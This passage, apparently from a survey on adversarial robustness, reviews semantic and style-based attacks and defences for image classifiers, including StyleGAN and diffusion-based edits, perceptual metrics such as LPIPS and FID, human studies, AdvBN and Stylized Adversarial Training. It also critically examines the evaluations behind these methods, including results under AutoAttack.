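Inversion is a problem for both kinds of model. StyleGAN may be unable to reproduce a given photograph from any input, so BoundStyle adjusts the generator as well as the latent code. A diffusion model can usually get closer, and a reversible process removes the error that builds up over the steps. But Stable Diffusion, which IDATA and preference alignment use, works on a compressed version of the photograph, and compressing and restoring it still loses some detail.

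Diffusion models cover more classes of image than StyleGAN. The StyleGAN attacks work best where a good generator exists, mostly for faces and a few kinds of scenes or objects, although Poursaeed and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 and note that versions exist for ImageNet. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge variety of captioned pictures, so the same model can alter photographs from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or of particular bird species and car models. Huang and Tang add that GANs are unstable to train and can produce only a narrow range of pictures as a result.

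StyleGAN's main advantage is speed. It produces a picture in one pass, and the gradient goes back through only that pass. A diffusion model runs its network once for every denoising step, and an attack has to repeat the whole sequence each time it updates the picture. Preference alignment also has to fit the additional weights to each photograph before the attack begins. This is practical for testing a classifier on a thousand pictures, but adversarial training needs new pictures for every batch. Even with StyleGAN, Shapira and colleagues had to cut BoundStyle from 30 iterations to three to finish training in four days on eight processors.

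## How is it checked that the images still look natural?

An altered image can look natural in the sense that people can't tell it from the original, that it looks like a real photograph, or that people still give it the right label. Papers often use one word for more than one of these senses. For example, Xue and colleagues define stealthiness as whether people can detect the perturbation, but their method aims to keep the image close to the distribution of natural photographs, which concerns whether it looks like a real photograph.

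The dog photograph shows that an image can have some of the three properties without the others. If we brighten it evenly by 30 levels, it clearly differs from the original, but it looks real and still shows a dog. If we cover it with coarse coloured speckle, people still recognise the dog, but nobody would take the picture for an ordinary photograph. If an image editor replaces the dog with a convincing truck, the picture looks real, but the label "dog" is wrong. A picture can also be indistinguishable from its original and still look fake, if the original came from an image generator and already looked fake.

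Only the correct label is part of the definition of an adversarial example. A correct label also matters most for training, because a wrongly labelled picture teaches the classifier a mistake. An attacker who wants to avoid notice mainly needs the picture to look realistic, since viewers rarely have the original for comparison.

### What the automatic measures compute

Pixel distance can be large even when a person sees no important change, and it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Huang and Tang give an example where pixel noise with a small $L_\infty$ distance is easier to notice than the larger but smoother changes of an unrestricted attack.

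LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the two pictures' features in a network trained to classify photographs:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x')) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)$ is the vector of all channel values at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, scaled to length 1. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. $w_l$ contains a weight for each channel, fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to the original.

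Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with values 3 and 4 for the original picture and 4 and 3 for the altered one. Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the channels differ by −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying these differences by weights of 1 and 0.5, then squaring and adding them, gives a distance of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the altered picture had values of 6 and 8 instead, scaling would give (0.6, 0.8) for both pictures, and the distance would be zero.

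LPIPS is less sensitive than pixel distance to small changes in brightness or texture, but it still compares images position by position. A natural-looking picture of the same bedroom from another angle can therefore have a large LPIPS distance from the original. A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies, since a short extra stroke can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8.

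A discriminator can score an image without comparing it to the original. It estimates the probability that the image is real or, in AdvGAN's case, unaltered, so its score is intended to measure realism. But the score depends on how good the discriminator is. A score near 0.5 may mean that the image looks real or that the discriminator has learned very little. A generator trained against a discriminator also learns to exploit that discriminator's particular weaknesses, which makes the same discriminator's score an unreliable measure of how natural the generated images look.

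FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of pictures. A classifier called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors for real photographs ($r$) and generated pictures ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real photographs, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

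FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it can't show whether any single image looks natural, and a few ruined images among thousands of good ones barely change it. It also doesn't use labels, so swapping the labels of all the dogs and trucks would leave it unchanged.

Poursaeed and colleagues made a similar comparison by eye. They extracted features from real faces and from images made by their StyleGAN attack and the earlier AC-GAN attack, then used t-SNE to plot each image as a point on a plane. The StyleGAN images mixed with the real faces, while the AC-GAN images were more separate. This suggests that the StyleGAN images were more realistic, but much of the difference may come from StyleGAN being a better generator.

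### Do the measures agree with people?

None of these studies collected both human judgements and LPIPS or FID scores for the same adversarial pictures, so the comparisons here are indirect. They still show some clear mismatches between the scores and the judgements.

SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures. A high score means that the outlines and shading have survived, but SSIM is largely insensitive to implausible colours. Jiang and colleagues, whose own attack uses preference alignment, measured it for cAdv, an attack that recolours photographs. cAdv scored 0.98, compared with 0.69 for their own attack on the latent. Its LPIPS distance was also lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.23, but they judged that its colour changes made the pictures look less authentic. When Xu and colleagues compared the same kind of recolouring with their feature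 space attack, people found the recoloured picture more realistic only 33% of the time.

Scores that rate a picture without comparing it to an original can also mislead, because a polished picture can score well without being a believable photograph. Diffusion models tend to make pictures look polished. On a score Jiang and colleagues used to predict how attractive people would find a picture, unaltered photographs got 4.99, while the two highest-scoring attacks, ACA and their own attack, got 5.38 and 5.39. Even reconstructing the photographs without attacking them raised the score to 5.13.

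Feature distance can also rank two attacks in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues compared targeted PGD with their own attack on an ImageNet network defended against pixel noise. The PGD pictures were closer to the originals in pixels, with an $L_2$ distance of 19.5 compared with 69.1, but farther away in VGG-19's normalised features, at 375 compared with 283. In what appears to be the same setting, people preferred the PGD picture 60% of the time, which matches the ranking by pixel distance. This is only one pair of attacks, and VGG-19 distance lacks LPIPS's fitted weights, but the result is a reason not to assume that feature distance is always closer to human perception than pixel distance.

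Measures based on networks are also vulnerable to attack. In the untargeted version of the same experiment, PGD changed each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels. It still moved the VGG-19 features by 227, although it wasn't aimed at VGG-19. The style attack moved them by 236, with an $L_2$ distance in pixels six times as large. An attacker who used the gradient of LPIPS or of Inception's features could presumably shift these measures much more, and could also look for visible changes that they miss.

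An attack can exploit a measure in this way without anyone intending it. IDATA, for instance, includes LPIPS in its loss, so its low LPIPS distance partly shows that the search worked. To show that the images look better, the researchers would need a measure that the attack did not optimise.

Jiang and colleagues accept that numerical measures cannot fully capture visual consistency, so they also compare the images by eye. They describe visible noise in the Diff-PGD images, altered structure in ACA's, and only subtle changes in their own. Readers can check the examples, but there are only a few, and the inventors of an attack are not neutral judges of its images. Studies with outside viewers are better evidence if the viewers are asked about the right kind of naturalness.

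### Choosing the more realistic picture

In the main test of the feature space attack, Xu and colleagues showed people 50 pairs of pictures, each with an original and its altered version, and asked which one was realistic. After five practice rounds, participants saw each pair for three seconds, and ten people judged each pair. The 110 people who completed the study chose the altered picture as the realistic one 41.9% of the time.

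If people saw no difference, they would choose the altered picture about half the time. One interpretation of the 41.9% is that viewers spotted the altered picture in about 16% of trials and guessed in the rest, since guessing on the remaining 84% gives 42%. That is a fairly good result for the attack, though three seconds leaves little time to look for flaws. The 41.9% also seems to be an average over several attack strengths, so the strongest version may have been easier to spot.

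However, a result of 50% wouldn't prove that the two pictures look the same. People might see that one bedroom is yellow and the other blue, but find both equally realistic. An attack could also make some pictures look worse than the originals and others better, and the two effects could cancel out. To test whether people can tell the pictures apart, the researchers would have to ask them directly, for example by showing the original and asking which of two other pictures is an exact copy.

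Xu and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare their attack with others:

| Other attack | People preferring the other attack | People preferring the feature space attack | Success of the other attack | Success of the feature space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, against a defended network | 60% | 40% | 58% | 88% |
| Semantic attack (recolouring) | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| HSV attack (shifting hue and saturation) | 20% | 79% | 64% | 100% |

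The feature space attack did well against both colour attacks. The HSV attack shifts every pixel's colour in the same way, so skin and grass may turn purple. The feature space attack can change an object differently from its background. Xu and colleagues also compared the feature space attack with one that searches a generator's latent codes and one that applies artistic styles, and at least 67% of people preferred the feature space images in each comparison.

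People preferred PGD's images to the method's, although the paper calls the two comparable in quality. They did so even though the defence forced PGD to use noise of up to about 0.06 per value, roughly twice the usual budget of 8/255. But PGD fooled the network much less often, so choosing between the two methods means trading realism against success rate. At equal success rates, PGD would probably have needed more noise and might have lost its advantage in realism.

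The study cannot show how much of the damage comes from the change of style, because encoding and decoding a photograph alters it even without an attack. To separate the two effects, people would also have to compare the originals with pictures that had been encoded and decoded without an attack. A better decoder might remove many of the flaws they noticed.

### Right label, doubtful photograph

Poursaeed and colleagues tested labels and realism separately, and included a control for realism. To test the labels, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers labelled 2,400 pictures from each of the two attacks, noise and style, with 200 pictures from each of ten scene classes and two object classes. Three workers labelled each picture from a list of possible classes, and the majority vote counted as its label.

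The majority was right for 99.7% of the noise pictures and 98.7% of the style pictures, so about 7 noise pictures and 31 style pictures got a wrong label. Some of the style pictures had become unrecognisable. These results support using the pictures in training with their original labels.

These results are slightly less conclusive than they look. A majority vote hides single mistakes. If workers made mistakes independently, each could be wrong about 6.7% of the time and the majority would still be right for 98.7% of pictures. The real individual error rate was probably lower, since mistakes tend to cluster on the same few confusing pictures. Choosing from a list also makes the task easier, because a person may pick "bedroom" for a picture with melted furniture when no other class fits better. The attack stops as soon as the classifier errs, so the results don't extend to pictures that an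 attacker keeps changing after that point.

In a second experiment, workers judged whether pictures were real or generated. They called 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures real, compared with 74.3% for the noise attack and 70.8% for the style attack. With 2,400 pictures in each group, the 0.4-point drop for noise could easily be chance, but the 3.9-point drop for style probably isn't.

Workers judged 29.2% of the style pictures fake but mislabelled only 1.3%, so most of the pictures that failed the realism test must have passed the label test. About a quarter of the unaltered generated pictures also looked fake, so the attack itself does little harm to realism. How realistic the pictures are in absolute terms is less clear, because Poursaeed and colleagues also showed workers 2,400 real photographs but do not report how many the workers called real. StyleGAN's pictures were nearly as convincing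 as photographs if that figure was 76%, but much less so if it was 95%.

### Can people still match the faces?

For face recognition, the label is a person's identity, and a realistic edit can easily change it. Shapira and colleagues showed 181 volunteers 30 pairs of faces each and asked whether both pictures in a pair were of the same person. Ten pairs showed different people. The other twenty paired an unaltered photograph with either another unaltered photograph of the same person or one edited by BoundStyle or DiffPrivate.

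The table compares the volunteers with the average of the seven undefended recognition systems, each attacked with full knowledge of its parameters. The volunteers saw pairs from both datasets, LFW and VGG-Face.

| Attack and budget | People | Systems on LFW | Systems on VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
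| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2% | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8% | 98.5% | 66.5% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 35.4% | 16.3% |

People's accuracy fell sharply even at BoundStyle's smallest budget, from about 85% to 64.8% (95% confidence interval 59.5% to 70.1%), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. A loss of 20 points is large for an edit that is supposed to preserve identity, though Shapira and colleagues describe accuracy at this budget as high. Some of the loss may come from the inversion, whose effect can't be separated from that of the edit because the study included no faces that StyleGAN had reconstructed without editing.

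At the largest budget, people recognised only a third of the pairs. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the substantial drop at the largest budgets of both attacks, and say that these settings test the worst case and do not represent realistic use. But the average system did better than people at every BoundStyle budget on both datasets, whereas an adversarial example should fool the model more often than it fools people.

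BoundStyle may still produce some genuine adversarial examples. The systems and the volunteers may have failed on different pairs, and we can't tell from averages how often a system was wrong while people were right. At a budget of 3, this can have happened for at most about a third of the pairs, since people accepted no more than that. The comparison is also a little unfair to people. The volunteers were mostly judging strangers, and somebody who knew the person might recognize them despite an older face or a new pose. The systems also used a fixed threshold for accepting a match, while each volunteer decided how cautious to be.

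The result matters for training because BoundStyle's training version uses the budget of 3. The network learns to treat the original and edited faces as the same person, although most viewers would say that edits of this size show a different person. Cutting the attack to three iterations weakens it only partly, raising one system's accuracy on LFW from 39.5% to 51.2%.

DiffPrivate shows the opposite pattern at its largest budget, where people did better than the systems on both datasets. It therefore looks like the better attack by the definition of an adversarial example, but we would also expect this pattern if some of the attack's effect came from faint pixel noise, which affects networks far more than people.

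### Finding hidden pixel noise

An attack called semantic is supposed to fool the network through meaningful changes, such as an older face or softer light. But if the search can also alter fine detail, it may find noise that fools the network, while the visible edits contribute little. Training on such images might teach the network to resist noise instead of changes in age or lighting. Looking at the images won't show whether this has happened, because the noise is too faint to see.

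One method is to measure how fine the changes are. Shapira and colleagues subtracted the original picture from the altered one and applied a Fourier transform, which writes the difference $\delta$ as a sum of waves. Slow waves across the picture describe broad changes such as shading, and fast ones describe fine detail. They then computed the share of the energy in waves beyond a frequency $r$:

$$E(r) = \frac{\sum_{\|k\| > r} |\hat\delta(k)|^2}{\sum_k |\hat\delta(k)|^2}$$

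where $k$ is the frequency of a wave and $|\hat\delta(k)|^2$ is its energy. The faster $E(r)$ falls, the broader the changes. For BoundStyle, more than 90% of the energy lay within a frequency of about 15, while DiffPrivate needed about 30 to reach the same share.

This shows that DiffPrivate makes finer changes, but not which changes fool the network, because a change with little energy can still have a large effect. Suppose an edit brightens a face evenly by 30 levels and also adds noise of 3 levels to every pixel. The noise contributes only 9/(900 + 9), or about 1%, of the energy, but it might cause all of the errors. The 10% of BoundStyle's energy outside the measured range could easily include such noise. DiffPrivate's extra fine detail might also play no part in fooling the network, for example if the diffusion model just redraws hair and skin slightly differently.

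A filter test is more informative because it measures the effect on the network. The tester passes the altered picture through a filter that removes fine noise but keeps the visible edit, such as JPEG compression or a slight blur. If the network then recognises the person again, the attack probably depended on the noise. The attacker must not know about the filter, because they could then design noise that survives it.

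Shapira and colleagues tested six standard filters against attacks on undefended networks. The filters raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points against BoundStyle, and by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate with a ResNet network. Elsewhere, the paper gives 36.6 points for filters, but its detailed results attribute that figure to DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model.

The filters didn't undo DiffPrivate completely. With the RepVGG network on LFW, DiffPrivate's largest budget reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 38.0%, and the best filter raised it to 69.9%, recovering about half of the loss. The remaining loss could come from the visible edit or from noise that the filter left behind, so these results don't show that DiffPrivate works only by adding pixel noise.

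Another check is whether training a network to resist PGD noise also makes it more resistant to a supposedly semantic attack. If it does, the attack probably uses similar noise. Shapira and colleagues trained a ResNet on BoundStyle's edits, once with additional PGD noise and once without. Adding the noise raised accuracy under DiffPrivate by 6.9 to 9.3 points at DiffPrivate's three largest budgets, but changed accuracy under BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction, which is two or three of the 216 LFW pairs.

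These tests agree well enough to suggest that DiffPrivate relies on fine noise and that BoundStyle mostly does not. They would miss a broad, faint pattern that means nothing to people, because filters don't remove broad patterns. A more direct test would split the difference between the original and altered images into low and high frequencies, add each part to the original separately, and check which one fools the network.

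BoundStyle's main directions of change also support the view that its edits are semantic. Shapira and colleagues found them with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the edits vary most. These need not be the ones that cause the errors. The directions include age, pose and lighting, as well as nose shape and face width, which may explain why people failed to match the faces. We use both of these features to recognise people, so an attack can avoid pixel noise entirely and still change the correct label.

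## How can style be used in training without generating whole images?

Generating a natural-looking image for every example in every batch is slow, even with StyleGAN. But a trainer, unlike most attackers, can change the network's internal activations. One method changes the style statistics of a layer's activations without turning them back into an image. Another adds faint noise to the pixels, using the style of a second photograph to choose the noise.

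### Adversarial Batch Normalization

Adversarial Batch Normalization, or AdvBN, is a layer that perturbs feature statistics during training. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, start from a ResNet-50 that can already classify ImageNet and split it after its second convolutional stage. The early part turns a batch of pictures into features $f$. AdvBN sits at the split and alters them, and the late part $g_\theta$ classifies the result. For each channel, the layer computes

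$$f_{\text{adv}} = \delta_\sigma\,(f - \mu(f)) + \delta_\mu\,\mu(f), \qquad |\delta_\sigma - 1| \le \varepsilon,\; |\delta_\mu - 1| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mu(f)$ is the channel's mean over the batch. The factor $\delta_\sigma$ scales the deviation and $\delta_\mu$ scales the mean, so factors of 1 change nothing. This is close to the feature augmentation of Xu and colleagues, except that they chose the factors separately for each picture. AdvBN uses the same factors for the whole batch of 256 pictures.

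PGD finds the factors, using the loss of the late part:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \tau\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta L(g_\theta(f_{\text{adv}}), y)),\; 1-\varepsilon,\; 1+\varepsilon\big)$$

Shu and colleagues used six steps with $\tau$ = 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ = 1.1. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3, and the factors $\delta_\sigma$ and $\delta_\mu$ both start at 1. If the loss rises with $\delta_\sigma$ and falls with $\delta_\mu$, the first step changes them to 1.2 and 0.8, and the values become 0, 1.2, 2.4 and 6.

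AdvBN's factors can range from −0.1 to 2.1, much wider than the range of about 0.67 to 1.5 that Xu and colleagues used in untargeted attacks. With a deviation factor of −0.1 and a mean factor of 2.1, the four values become 6.5, 6.4, 6.3 and 6.0. The pattern has almost disappeared, and the position that had the highest value now has the lowest. AdvBN can therefore erase part of the content as well as change the style.

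The training objective adds the loss on the perturbed features to the loss on the clean ones:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(g_\theta(f_{\text{adv}}), y) + L(g_\theta(f), y)\Big]$$

Fine-tuning updates only the late part of the network, so the gradient never has to pass through the early part. It took 20 passes through the training data, or about 48 hours on four graphics cards. Placing AdvBN after the fourth stage instead of the second cut the time to 15 hours, but the network did worse on all the shifted test sets that Shu and colleagues tried.

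The late part also contains batch normalization layers, which store the typical mean and deviation of each channel for use at test time. Shu and colleagues followed AdvProp in storing a second set of these statistics for the perturbed features, so that the distorted values would not affect how the network handles ordinary photographs.

Unlike the feature space attack, AdvBN doesn't need a decoder, because the late part of the network accepts features directly. Omitting the decoder reduces computation and avoids reconstruction errors, but it also removes any check that the features could come from a real picture. AdvBN has no content loss, and people cannot inspect its training examples as they can StyleGAN's.

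### What the perturbed features look like

To illustrate the effect of AdvBN, and not as part of training, Shu and colleagues placed it between a VGG-19 encoder and a decoder trained to reproduce the encoder's input. The decoded pictures differed from the originals in colour, texture and edges. A dog's fur became smooth, a zebra lost its stripes, and other pictures gained textures or took on unnatural hues. Training on such features plausibly discourages a network from relying too heavily on texture and colour. The zebra fits this explanation less well, because people recognise zebras partly by their stripes.

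These pictures are only a rough guide to what the ResNet learns from, because they show VGG-19's features. When Shu and colleagues used the early layers of a ResNet-50 as the encoder, most of the decoded pictures had extreme contrast and fine textures that were hard to make out. Shu and colleagues suggest that ResNet's features may be more sensitive to the perturbation, or that the layers they used were shallower. The training examples probably look less natural than the published pictures.

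### Results on shifted versions of ImageNet

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test pictures that nobody designed to fool the classifier, such as fog or a different camera. Shu and colleagues used four test sets to imitate such shifts. ImageNet-C contains pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-Instagram contains pictures altered with 20 photo filters. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and Stylized ImageNet contains photographs redrawn in the style of random paintings.

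The ImageNet-C column shows mean corruption error, where lower is better and each error rate is adjusted for the difficulty of the corruption. The other columns show accuracy.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error | Instagram | Sketch | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 67.2% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| With stylised pictures | 73.8 | 68.5% | 26.9% | 10.4% |
| With PGD noise on pixels | 73.7 | 68.2% | 25.3% | 9.1% |
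| AdvBN | 72.7 | 69.5% | 27.9% | 11.9% |
| AutoAugment | 72.1 | 70.1% | 26.7% | 8.2% |
| AutoAugment and AdvBN | 68.6 | 71.1% | 30.3% | 14.1% |
| AugMix | 68.4 | 70.4% | 28.5% | 11.2% |
| AugMix and AdvBN | 64.6 | 71.1% | 28.7% | 13.6% |

AutoAugment and AugMix alter training pictures with ordinary image operations. AdvBN's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 77.0%, slightly above the 76.1% of ordinary training, so the gains did not reduce clean accuracy.

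The comparison with AutoAugment is the most convincing because both networks were fine-tuned for the same number of passes. Adding AdvBN lowered the corruption error by 3.5 points and raised accuracy on all three other sets. In the AugMix comparison, only the AdvBN network received the extra fine-tuning, which may explain some of the difference. The gains there were also uneven. At the highest severity, AdvBN lowered the error rate under Gaussian noise from 94% to 84%, but raised it under motion blur from 71% to 80%.

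The results on sketches and stylised pictures need a larger correction. For these two sets, Shu and colleagues used the second set of stored statistics, which they chose after checking how far an ordinary network's accuracy fell on each set. Someone using the classifier would rarely have the labelled pictures from the new conditions that this check requires. With the main statistics, AdvBN alone reached 26.4% on sketches and only 9.0% on stylised pictures, about the same as the PGD baseline. Shu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the six PGD steps from results on the same test sets, which would make the figures slightly too high.

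AdvBN also improved the segmentation of driving scenes. Shu and colleagues trained a segmentation network on synthetic scenes from one kind of road, season and light, then tested it on others. When they trained on a city in spring and tested on the same city at night, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 49.7% with ordinary training, 50.2% with PGD training and 55.4% with AdvBN. AdvBN was best or tied for best in 16 of the 18 combinations where training and test conditions differed.

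The method's inventors ran both sets of experiments. The later object-by-object version in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* is stronger evidence that the idea is useful than that AdvBN's specific numbers are correct.

### Resistance to natural shift is not resistance to an attacker

A test of natural shift averages over changes that somebody fixed in advance, while an attack looks for the worst change for each picture. With $K$ fixed changes $T_k$ and $N$ pictures, the two accuracies are

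$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[F(T_k(x_i)) = y_i\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\delta\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the classifier $F$ gives the right label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network labels 70 of the 75 corrupted versions of every picture correctly. Its average accuracy is 93%, but an attacker who can choose the version fools it every time. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public benchmark for robust classifiers, keeps the two apart in the same way, using average accuracy for corruptions.

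AdvBN searches for bad statistics during training, but Shu and colleagues report no tests of the trained network against an attacker, whether with pixel PGD or with a style attack that uses that network's gradients. Their closest test used a fixed set of decoded pictures whose features AdvBN had perturbed with VGG-19's gradients. The ordinary network labelled 1.6% of them correctly and the AdvBN-trained network 4.7%. On pictures passed through the same encoder and decoder without perturbation, the accuracies were 45.8% and 46.8%.

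So AdvBN training gave very little protection even against pictures made with AdvBN. The low accuracy may overstate the weakness, because the wide bound may have destroyed some objects and nobody checked whether people could still recognise them. But the result gives no reason to expect AdvBN training to protect against the feature space attack.

Training against an attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to natural shift either. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) tested several CIFAR-10 networks on 18 kinds of corruption. A network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered pictures, averaged 76.6% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for an ordinarily trained network. The gap was widest for changes in contrast, where the TRADES network scored 43.1% and the ordinary one 92.1%.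 But the TRADES network is far more accurate under PGD, which reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

### Gram matrices and the stylised perturbation

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* describes Stylized Adversarial Training (SAT), a method designed to resist pixel attacks without losing accuracy on clean or corrupted pictures. For each training picture $x$, SAT picks a random target picture $x_t$ from another class and computes a small additive perturbation that moves $x$ towards $x_t$ in three respects.

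One of these is style, which Naseer and colleagues describe with the Gram matrix of early style transfer. If $f_{ip}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $p$, the entries of the matrix are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p f_{ip}\, f_{jp}$$

Suppose a picture has three positions and two channels, "brown" with values (2, 0, 1) and "rough edge" with values (3, 1, 0). The diagonal entries are 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 and 9 + 1 + 0 = 10, and the entry for the brown and edge pair is 6 + 0 + 0 = 6. If the target picture has the same brown channel but edge values of (0, 3, 1), its diagonal entries are also 5 and 10, but its entry for the pair is 1. Each feature is equally strong overall in both pictures, but in the target the strongest brown and edge values fall at different positions.

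The style loss adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. In the example, the entry for the pair appears twice, so the loss is 25 + 25 = 50. The content loss compares the features position by position. The class-boundary loss is the ordinary classification loss with the target's label in place of the true one. SAT combines them as

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \alpha\,\|G(x) - G(x_t)\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|F_l(x) - F_l(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\, L_{ce}(x, y_t)$$

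and takes a single step to reduce the total:

$$\bar{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{adv}})$$

Here $F_l$ denotes the features at layer $l$ of the classifier being trained, so SAT needs no separate encoder. The weights $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from tests on validation data, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is 8/255.

If $x$ shows a dog and $x_t$ a truck, the result is still a photograph of the dog, with every pixel value changed by at most eight brightness levels. A person won't see the truck's colours or surface in it, whereas AdvCam makes the chosen style visible. The style loss influences whether each pixel value rises or falls, while the pixel budget keeps the change faint. The perturbation is therefore additive but optimised using a style loss, so the two families can be combined.

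Attackers also combine the additive and style-based families. *STAR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines style transfer with a "reverse" perturbation that works against the attack during the search. The goal is to find images that fool other networks as well as the substitute network the attacker used to compute them.

Style helps SAT as one component, but tests by Naseer and colleagues don't support relying on it alone. They trained networks with different combinations of losses. Used alone, the style loss gave the least robustness, the content loss gave more, and the class-boundary loss gave the most. Style and content together did better than the class-boundary loss alone, and all three together did best.

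### The max-margin objective

SAT then trains the classifier to undo the move towards the target. It uses the loss

$$L_m = \max\big\{\|F_l(x) - F_l(\bar{x})\|_p - \|F_l(x) - F_l(x_t)\|_p + m,\; 0\big\}$$

Training reduces the first distance, between the features of the clean and altered dog, and increases the second, between the features of the dog and the truck. The margin $m$ sets how much larger the second distance must be before the loss reaches zero. If the distances are 3 and 5 and the margin is 4, the loss is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. It would fall to zero if the second distance grew to 7 or the first shrank to 1. The full objective is a weighted sum of $L_m$ and the classification loss on the altered picture with its correct label.

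Since SAT takes only one attack step for each batch, it is faster than ordinary adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues report 11.6 hours on one processor, compared with 23.6 for PGD training and 29.2 for TRADES. A known risk is that networks can overfit to single-step perturbations. Choosing a new target picture each time makes the perturbations more varied, which may reduce this overfitting.

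### Accuracy under stronger attacks

The first three columns of the table show Naseer and colleagues' results for WideResNet networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, taken from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and a search that needs no gradients. RobustBench tested public versions of the networks, which may differ slightly from those in the other columns.

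| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 53.7% | 53.1% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| SAT | 93.3% | 80.7% | 71.8% | not listed |

SAT is clearly the best in every column on the original tests. Its accuracy fell only to 78.2% when Naseer and colleagues increased PGD from 20 steps to 1,000. A smaller network, ResNet-18, reached 92.1% clean accuracy and 62.5% under Carlini-Wagner.

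But the AutoAttack column shows why those tests aren't enough. Standard adversarial training and TRADES kept nearly all of their measured robustness, while feature scattering lost 24 points and fell below both. Such losses were common at the time. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, found lower accuracy than originally claimed in 48 of 49 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them.

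*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) suggests why feature scattering looked more robust than it was. With 100 steps per picture, PGD left the network 54.6% accurate. An attack with the same number of steps, but with starting points chosen to vary the network's outputs, lowered accuracy to 42.9%. The same change lowered accuracy for TRADES by less than a point. PGD from an ordinary starting point had therefore missed errors within the budget around many of the pictures. According to *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), this can happen even when the gradient looks usable, because one part of the attack's loss can dominate the gradient and lead the search in a poor direction.

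Naseer and colleagues checked SAT for gradient masking. Attacks transferred from other networks were weaker than white-box attacks, PGD was stronger than a single-step attack, and accuracy fell as the budget grew. These checks are sensible, but feature scattering also passed them in their own results. For example, its accuracy was 80.0% under PGD examples from an adversarially trained network and 70.5% under white-box PGD, which is the expected order. Feature scattering was still much less accurate under AutoAttack, so passing these checks doesn't rule out gradient masking in SAT.

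SAT also resembles the defences that failed. Like feature scattering, it smooths the labels and trains with an attack on features that needs little compute. Another of its baselines, the prototype conformity loss, pushes classes apart in feature space. Naseer and colleagues report 46.7% accuracy for that method under PGD on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists a public version at 0.3% under AutoAttack.

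SAT's claimed robustness is also high enough to raise doubt. The leading network on RobustBench reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, using a very large WideResNet and 300 million extra synthetic images. SAT's claimed result is within two points of this, although it came several years earlier and used only CIFAR-10's own training images. If SAT lost 24 points, as feature scattering did, its robustness would be about 48%, better than standard adversarial training but worse than TRADES. The actual loss could be larger or smaller.

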